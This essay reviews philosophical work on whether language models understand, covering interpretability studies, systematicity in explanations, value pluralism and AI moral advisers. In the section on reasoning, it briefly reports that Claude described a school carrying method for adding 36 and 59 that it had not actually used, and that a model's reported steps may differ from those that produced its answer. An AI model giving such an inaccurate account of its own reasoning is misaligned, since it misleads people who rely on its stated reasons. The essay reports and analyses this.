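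A model has many more features than neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features, and researchers cannot identify features by looking at single neurons. To separate the features, Templeton and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the model's internal states while using only a few of its own units at a time. One unit corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It was most active only when the bridge was present, so it was specific to that bridge rather than to bridges or famous landmarks in general. Claude would normally have said that it had no physical form, but when the researchers fixed the unit at ten times its normal maximum and asked about its form, Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

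This last step matters most because it shows that the feature helps produce the model's answers rather than just accompanying them. The answer was false, and it gives no evidence about what it is like to be Claude, if it is like anything. Researchers still argue about how reliably sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses.

Beckmann and Queloz's example of state-of-the-world understanding is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to produce legal moves, even in games whose openings were missing from that data. Legal moves are hard to work out from a list of earlier moves alone, because discs keep changing colour. Nanda and colleagues (2023) could read the state of all 64 squares from the model's internal activity with simple linear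 tests, provided they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. When researchers altered this internal representation of the board, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

The evidence for principled understanding comes from an even smaller network, which Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 = 13. At first the network memorised its examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. It had learned to treat each number *a* as an angle, 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number that sets how far the angle turns each time *a* increases by 1. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the return to 0 happens automatically. The network scores each possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* −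 *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is correct. When *k* is small, neighbouring answers score almost as high, and a larger *k* separates neighbours better but gives some more distant answers high scores too. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of *k*, which gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than the others.

Larger models are messier, with what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text to general rules, all running in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one pathway that estimates a total of around 92 and another that computes the last digit, 5, and the two together give 95. Other models contain a circuit (a set of components that jointly carry out a procedure) for checking whether an argument is logically valid, but cruder mechanisms that respond to whether the premises are believable can override it.

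The evidence is far from showing that language models generally understand what they say. Othello is a closed world with perfect information, and even there the model seems to fall back on shortcuts towards the end of a game. The clearest case of a learned principle comes from a toy network that performs only one task. Beckmann and Queloz also thought language models were much worse at finding a new principle on the spot than at using one learned in training. That assessment quickly became dated, since by May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes. But the solution alone does not show which internal mechanisms produced it.

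### Understanding without a single source

In 2025 Beckmann and Queloz saw the motley mix mainly as a reason for caution. We trust human explanations partly because people try to explain many facts by a few principles. We could not place the same trust in a model whose best circuits compete with a mass of shortcuts. In the 2026 manuscript, Queloz and Beckmann are less worried about this mix, which they now call polyphony. They argue that a crude mechanism can be part of a good one. For example, a rough estimate of the sum and its last digit are together enough to add 36 and 59, though neither is enough alone. Finding a shortcut in a model is therefore not enough to show that the model does not understand.

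They think it is also a mistake to look for a single place where understanding is located. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the older model GPT-2 twenty times for a circuit that could do a given task by itself, and found several with little overlap. If a circuit known to be good stays inactive, another may be performing the task.

Under their new definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry". This is, roughly, internal structure that matches the relevant parts of the subject closely enough to give right answers that aren't accidental. The model must contain such circuitry, the case must activate it, the model must apply it correctly, and the circuitry must control the output.

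A model of taxi routes shows why these conditions need separating. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict turns in Manhattan, and found that it sometimes implied impossible streets and did badly when forced to take detours. They concluded that it was far from recovering the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later found an accurate map in the model's internal activity, but the model lost track of its position on that map during long trips and detours. On the new definition, it presumably understands ordinary routes but not difficult ones, which is more informative than a single verdict on whether it knows Manhattan.

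The definition can also fit the doctor's problem. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and asked what else to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. By tracing which features activated which, they found that the answer depended on a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that explains the symptoms. When they suppressed this feature, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits a rival diagnosis. A doctor who knew this would have good reason to trust the answer.

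But she would not normally know it. Researchers need special tools and time to trace a single answer, and most of the findings come from models much smaller than today's best. Queloz himself holds that a conceptual need depends on people's capacities as well as their concerns. Doctors are not able to inspect a neural network, so the definition seems to suit the people who test models better than those who use them. Doctors would have to rely on the testers, much as they rely on drug regulators.

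Some researchers read the same kind of evidence more sceptically. When Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, it did so correctly. It then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft" but, when asked, correctly said that the words do not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "Potemkin understanding", a façade with nothing behind it. Queloz and Beckmann reply that there is something behind the façade, since the model can explain the rule and spot the mistake. They add that nobody can tell from the outputs alone whether the circuitry for writing the rhyme is missing or overridden. This is true, but the outputs do not show that the circuitry is there either.

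The gap between explaining and doing also matters for reasoning, the last of Queloz's three case studies. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Queloz and Beckmann think this gives a model more room to use and coordinate its existing circuitry, so it may understand things it would otherwise get wrong. But the steps a model reports may not be the ones that produced its answer. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used. Whether this mismatch matters depends on what people need the word "reasoning" for. They can rely on a mathematical proof once they have checked it, but to rely on a model's reasons for a diagnosis, they may need to know whether those reasons influenced the answer.

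## Systematic thought, explainability and moral questions in AI

A doctor who relies on a model's reasons also needs them to fit together. Suppose a model advises her against a drug for one patient because it raises blood pressure, then recommends it for a very similar patient and gives a different, equally sensible reason. She cannot rely on both answers. In *Explainability Through Systematicity*, Queloz (2025) asks how far people need an AI system's reasons to fit together in this way. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), he asks in which subjects they can expect this, and argues that they mostly cannot expect it in ethics.

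### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In cognitive science, "systematicity" usually means something narrower. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone able to think "John loves Mary" is also able to think "Mary loves John". This pattern, called Fodorian systematicity, is easy to explain if the mind works like a classical computer program, with separate symbols for John, Mary and loving that it can put in any order. A neural network stores information in the strengths of the connections between many simple units, and someone could build one that handled the first sentence but not the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could imitate a symbol system, but they argued that, unless it did, nothing about networks would explain why human thought has this pattern.

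Queloz thinks this challenge is now much weaker, because in practice networks have become good at recombining familiar parts. He cites a 2023 *Nature* article by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who achieved this with a training method that uses earlier rounds of learning to improve later ones.

He also rejects Fodor's theory, based on this pattern, that people think in a private inner language. Following the philosopher Gareth Evans, he argues that the pattern could come from people's abilities. Someone who thinks that John is happy and then that Harry is happy uses the same ability twice, that of having the concept of happiness. If people learn abilities that they can use in many thoughts, we should expect the pattern with or without inner symbols. This removes a reason to think that networks could never be systematic, though it doesn't show that any particular network is.

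### Macrosystematicity

With that challenge out of the way, Queloz returns to an older and more demanding ideal, which he finds in Kant and other eighteenth-century philosophers. Macrosystematicity is the degree to which a whole body of claims fits together, and it has five dimensions. Take a bank's AI system that explains its decisions about loans:

- **Consistency:** its claims do not contradict one another. It doesn't tell one applicant that a short job history counts against her and another that job history is irrelevant.
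- **Coherence:** its claims support one another. What it says about job history gives a reason for what it says about the risk of default.
- **Comprehensiveness:** it leaves no important gaps, for example by having nothing to say about the self-employed.
- **Principledness:** its particular decisions fall under general rules.
- **Parsimony:** it uses few rules, and doesn't invent a new one for each applicant.

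All five are matters of degree, and they can conflict, since covering every unusual applicant may take more rules. Nobody achieves them fully, and Queloz follows Kant in treating them as an ideal that guides thinking. His hard systematicity challenge is the task of building neural networks that strive for macrosystematicity. A network strives in this sense if it reliably tends to produce outputs that fit together and to correct those that do not, whether or not it wants anything.

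In 2025 Queloz thought that LLMs had yet to meet this challenge. He quotes the philosopher Cameron Buckner's complaint that models of GPT-3's generation meandered incoherently in longer conversations, and cites studies from 2021 to 2025 on contradictions and poor memory. A model could also contradict in one conversation what it had said in another. He attributes this partly to training, because predicting text does not directly reward consistency, and human raters can penalise a contradiction within a response much more easily than one between responses to different users.

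Queloz noted that the best models of 2025 were far more systematic than GPT-3, and developers have released several generations since, so his studies are a poor guide to how often current models contradict themselves. To find out, someone would have to ask a current model related questions in many separate conversations and check whether all its answers could be true together.

### What systematic thought is for

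People contradict themselves too, so it isn't obvious why they should hold machines to this ideal. Queloz answers as he does for concepts, by asking what people need the ideal for, and he finds that it serves five functions.

The most basic is constitutive, in that thinking about the world at all requires some concern for consistency. A stick looks straight in the air and bent when half of it is under water. Someone who saw no problem in this would not be treating the two appearances as appearances of one stick. If a chatbot tells a user that a shop is both open and closed, and shows no tendency to resolve the contradiction when the user objects, it no longer seems to have any view about the shop.

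Systematizing also has a hermeneutic function, as it helps people understand a claim by showing what supports it and what follows from it. If a network produces a scientific hypothesis without showing how that hypothesis relates to the data or to the principles of the field, researchers may not properly understand it. Queloz adds that the network's explanation can help them even if the network doesn't understand the hypothesis.

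The epistemological function is to help people decide what to believe. A reader who doubts a model's claim that a medieval king signed a treaty can check whether it fits with what historians know about the king's life. This test is useful but not sufficient, because a careful hoax can also be coherent. Queloz acknowledges a related warning from the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen, who holds that the real test of a theory is whether it agrees with observation.

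When people look for the principles behind particular judgements, they often discover conflicts they had missed, and Queloz calls this the critical function. An applicant could ask a hiring system for its general rules and then check whether it applied them to everyone. A model could also show its users that two of their own opinions conflict.

Finally, the didactic function is to make a subject easier to teach and remember. The sixteenth-century Protestant theologians who first called their books "systems" wanted to clear up confusion about what followers of the new faith should believe. An AI tutor can go further than a book by adding connections whenever a pupil asks for them. Queloz counts persuasiveness as part of this function, since an orderly presentation is also more convincing. But persuasiveness is only a benefit if the content is true, because a model's clear, orderly explanation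 of a mistake will mislead more people than a rambling one.

### Explanations that fit together

Queloz distinguishes how a network computed an output from why anyone should accept it. He thinks that users mostly care about the second question, and that explaining each output separately does not answer it. Suppose a bank's system rejects one applicant because changing jobs twice shows unreliability, and accepts another because changing jobs twice shows initiative. Each explanation would be reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the system can produce a principle to suit any decision. Users therefore need explanations that are consistent with one another and rest on a small number of shared principles. Queloz calls this "explainability through systematicity".

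In an earlier draft, *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, Queloz presented systematicity as something users need that explainability leaves out. In the published article, he treats explainability as one part of systematicity. The draft's claim seems easier to defend, because people want more from explanations than for them to fit together. If a bank's system applied an income rule to women and waived it for men, anyone who compared its decisions would notice, and Queloz has this kind of check in mind. But if the system chose an income rule because it would exclude mostly women, and then applied it to everyone, its explanations could be perfectly systematic. To discover the bias, someone would have to find out why the system used that rule. Queloz limits his argument to questions about outputs, but where fairness is at stake, people also need to know why the system used the rules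 it did.

Queloz thinks that how systematic an AI system should be depends on the system, the function people need it to serve, and who those people are. He briefly contrasts a network that detects breast cancer with one that predicts reoffending. A radiologist who uses a tumour detector mainly wants to know whether to trust its results. She can look at the scan herself or order a biopsy, and a good track record may be enough for her even if the detector can't provide any principle behind its results.

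By contrast, a defendant whose bail depends on a prediction that he will reoffend loses the chance to prove it wrong if the court keeps him in custody. He needs to see that the court applied the same standards to him as to everyone else, so he needs general principles and evidence that the system used them consistently. The system's developers may care more about the mechanism behind its errors. Someone who wants entertaining trivia needs hardly any of this, and would be bored by a system that derived everything from first principles.

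### Filling gaps in the data

People may need an AI system to be more systematic than its subject matter allows. Queloz approaches this problem through a remark that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made in a 2024 interview. Amodei was optimistic that models could learn about the world from incomplete and partly false text because, he said, there is a "relatively simple web of truth" into which lies do not fit.

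To show how such a web could help, Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid has a single x, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Someone who has forgotten that the x is not in the third column can work it out from other facts: there is exactly one x, it is not in the first or third row, and it is not in the right-hand square of the middle row. A model could in principle fill gaps in its data in the same way. It could also correct errors, much as a detective exposes witnesses who have agreed on a false story, because the story eventually conflicts with something the detective knows.

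False beliefs can spread through the same connections, and here Queloz cites a principle named after the medieval philosopher Walter Burley. Suppose *P* and *Q* are both true. *P* implies that either *P* is true or *Q* is false. If a reasoner who accepts this then mistakenly decides that *P* is false, it follows that *Q* is false too, whatever *Q* is about. The inference is valid, but the danger is smaller than it looks. The reasoner accepted "either *P* is true or *Q* is false" only because of *P*, so anyone sensible who gave up *P* would give that up too.

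A more important limit is that some facts do not follow from the others. In Rescher's grid, if you forget that there is only one x, knowing where that x is does not rule out a second one. Gap-filling therefore works best in subjects where a few principles settle many questions. The AI proofs that OpenAI (2026) describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* are consistent with this, since mathematical truths follow from one another, but they do not test Queloz's premise about morality.

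### Conflicts of value

That premise comes from Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, and from Williams, who developed Berlin's view and defended it with him in a 1994 article. According to their value pluralism, there are many distinct values and no single value underlying them all. These values are often incompatible, even for one person with plenty of time and resources. Being truthful can mean being unkind, and liberty can conflict with equality, as Williams maintained against Dworkin. Values are also often incommensurable, with no common unit for weighing them and no fixed order of priority. People can still have good reasons for preferring one value to another in a particular case, but they cannot derive the answer from a general rule.

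Queloz concludes that ethics and politics are largely asystematic domains, subjects in which the truths do not form one consistent, interlinked whole. He supports this with Williams's account of regret. If you discover that two of your factual beliefs conflict, you know that at least one is false, and you should drop it once you find out which. But if you break a promise to a friend to help someone who is injured, you still owe your friend an apology even if you did the right thing, because the promise still mattered, though less than helping did.

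Williams also argued, with the philosopher David Wiggins, that ethics has no hidden level like the one physicists find beneath everyday objects. Our values come from many traditions, and Queloz asks why such a messy history should have produced a tidy system.

Utilitarians and many Kantians would disagree. The psychologist Joshua Greene wants people to make their values consistent before they put them into machines, and recommends utilitarianism partly because it offers a single system for weighing them. A Kantian might say that when two duties seem to conflict, one of them is only apparent, because nobody can have a duty to do two things that they cannot do together. Queloz does not try to refute these views in detail, and most of his conclusions begin with "if pluralists are right". In a draft of *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, he described the pluralist claim as the view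 that truth in such subjects is "not necessarily systematic". The published abstract uses the much stronger phrase "largely asystematic".

Even if pluralism is true, moral truths are probably consistent. "Honesty is a reason to tell her" and "kindness is a reason not to tell her" can both be true without contradiction, just as a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. Pluralism better supports the claim that moral truths are poorly connected. You can't infer how much kindness matters in a situation from how much honesty matters there. This is enough for Queloz's argument, since a model needs such connections to fill gaps.

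This is a problem for the defendant, who needs a court to apply general principles consistently. If liberty and public safety have no fixed order of priority, those principles do not come from moral truth. Queloz traces the demand for them to public authority, because judges and hospital ethics committees have to show that they treat like cases alike. A court can adopt a rule for weighing safety against liberty and follow it consistently without pretending to have discovered it. But somebody has to choose that rule, and an AI system cannot find it just by becoming more coherent.

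### Will models make less progress in ethics?

If moral truths do not follow from one another, a model cannot work out missing ones from those it has already learned. Queloz infers that models will find it significantly harder to cover ethics than subjects like geography. This is plausible for moral problems unlike any in the training data. But a subject can be unsystematic and still be easy to learn from examples. English irregular verbs follow few rules, and models get them right because they have seen them so often. Models may learn about many moral problems the same way, since people have written an enormous amount about them.

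Queloz himself cites an experiment in which people rated practical advice from GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column. The experiment measured how good the advice seemed, which is weaker evidence than a measure of how good it was. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests of moral competence mainly check whether models match human judgements, and may not measure the reasoning that models need in real use. A fair test of Queloz's prediction would compare how well a model answers unfamiliar moral problems with how well it answers factual questions equally far from its training data.

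Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the trouble Queloz found in ethics to neural networks rather than to ethics itself. They think nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees systematic behaviour in any subject. They borrow a comparison with Ptolemy's astronomy from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and had to add a special assumption to explain why Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun. In Copernicus's system, this follows from the arrangement of the planets. Eponon and colleagues regard training on human feedback, or getting a model to write out its steps, as additions like Ptolemy's. They propose a design called ReSynth, with separate components for reasoning, purpose and memory, from which systematic behaviour would follow automatically.

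Eponon and colleagues' proposal is less of an alternative to Queloz's view than it seems, because they are mostly concerned with recombining familiar parts, as Fodor was, while Queloz is concerned with whether a whole body of claims fits together. A better design might make a model perfect at recombining ideas, but the model still could not derive one value from another if the two were unconnected. A network can also be reliable without a guarantee that it will be. Much of their evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier, including some that failed to chain two school-level maths problems, and is of little use for judging models that now prove research theorems. ReSynth is still a conceptual proposal, and they accept that it is an open empirical question whether the most important uses of AI require systematicity at all.

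### Moral advice and the person who acts on it

One way to respond to pluralism is to build models that represent conflicts of value, as Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024) did with Kaleido. When a user describes a situation, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido generates a hundred considerations and removes those that are irrelevant or repetitive. It then gives each remaining one a relevance score and predicts whether it supports or opposes the action. Queloz thinks this could be useful for reminding people of considerations they had overlooked. But Kaleido learned from text generated by GPT-4, so its relevance score is closer to the chance that GPT-4 would have mentioned a consideration than to how much that consideration matters to the person deciding.

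He does not think better data would close this gap, because "What should I do?" can mean two things. It can be a request for the course of action that the relevant considerations favour, which an adviser might answer very well. But someone who accepts that answer can still ask whether to act on it, and only that person can decide. Queloz takes this idea from Williams, who held that practical thought is radically first-personal. He admits that the idea applies even if all values fit together, but claims that conflicts of value leave the individual with more to decide.

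Queloz argues that someone who resolves always to follow a trusted AI adviser would still have to decide when and how to act on each recommendation. This isn't very convincing, since they could ask the adviser about that too. He seems right that nobody can hand over the final decision to act, but a person who approves every recommendation without thinking still makes that decision. The same is true of someone who obeys a priest or a parent, so the argument gives no special reason to distrust machines.

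The draft gives a better reason for people to keep deliberating. Queloz imagines choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting when neither is better overall. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that people can create reasons by committing themselves to an option. Queloz suggests that they may instead discover what matters most to them, which they have to do themselves. Someone who took up philosophy only because a model had recommended it might have made a good choice, but the choice would express less of who they are. This explains well why people should choose their own careers. It is less relevant to a hospital deciding who gets the last intensive-care bed, because patients would rather the decision didn't depend on the doctors' personalities.

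Several philosophers have proposed training AI moral advisers on each user's values. Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, argues that the personal nature of moral decisions is a reason to prefer general advisers. An adviser that had already worked out what mattered to you would leave you less to find out for yourself. In a reply, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) develops her argument and adds that general advisers have fundamental limitations too. On his premises, a general adviser can either list conflicting considerations without ranking them, which leaves the hardest part undone, or rank them by a standard that the user may not share.

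Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, defends a personalised adviser that reasons with its users, involving them in the decision and confronting them with differences between their stated values and their behaviour. In a commentary, Queloz objected on political grounds that whoever controls such an adviser could use it to manipulate people who have much less power. He proposed several constraints, including that people should be able to contest publicly the norms an adviser follows. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replies that his design should rule out interference by third parties if developers honour it. But Queloz is largely worried about developers who would not honour it, and a good design does not stop them.
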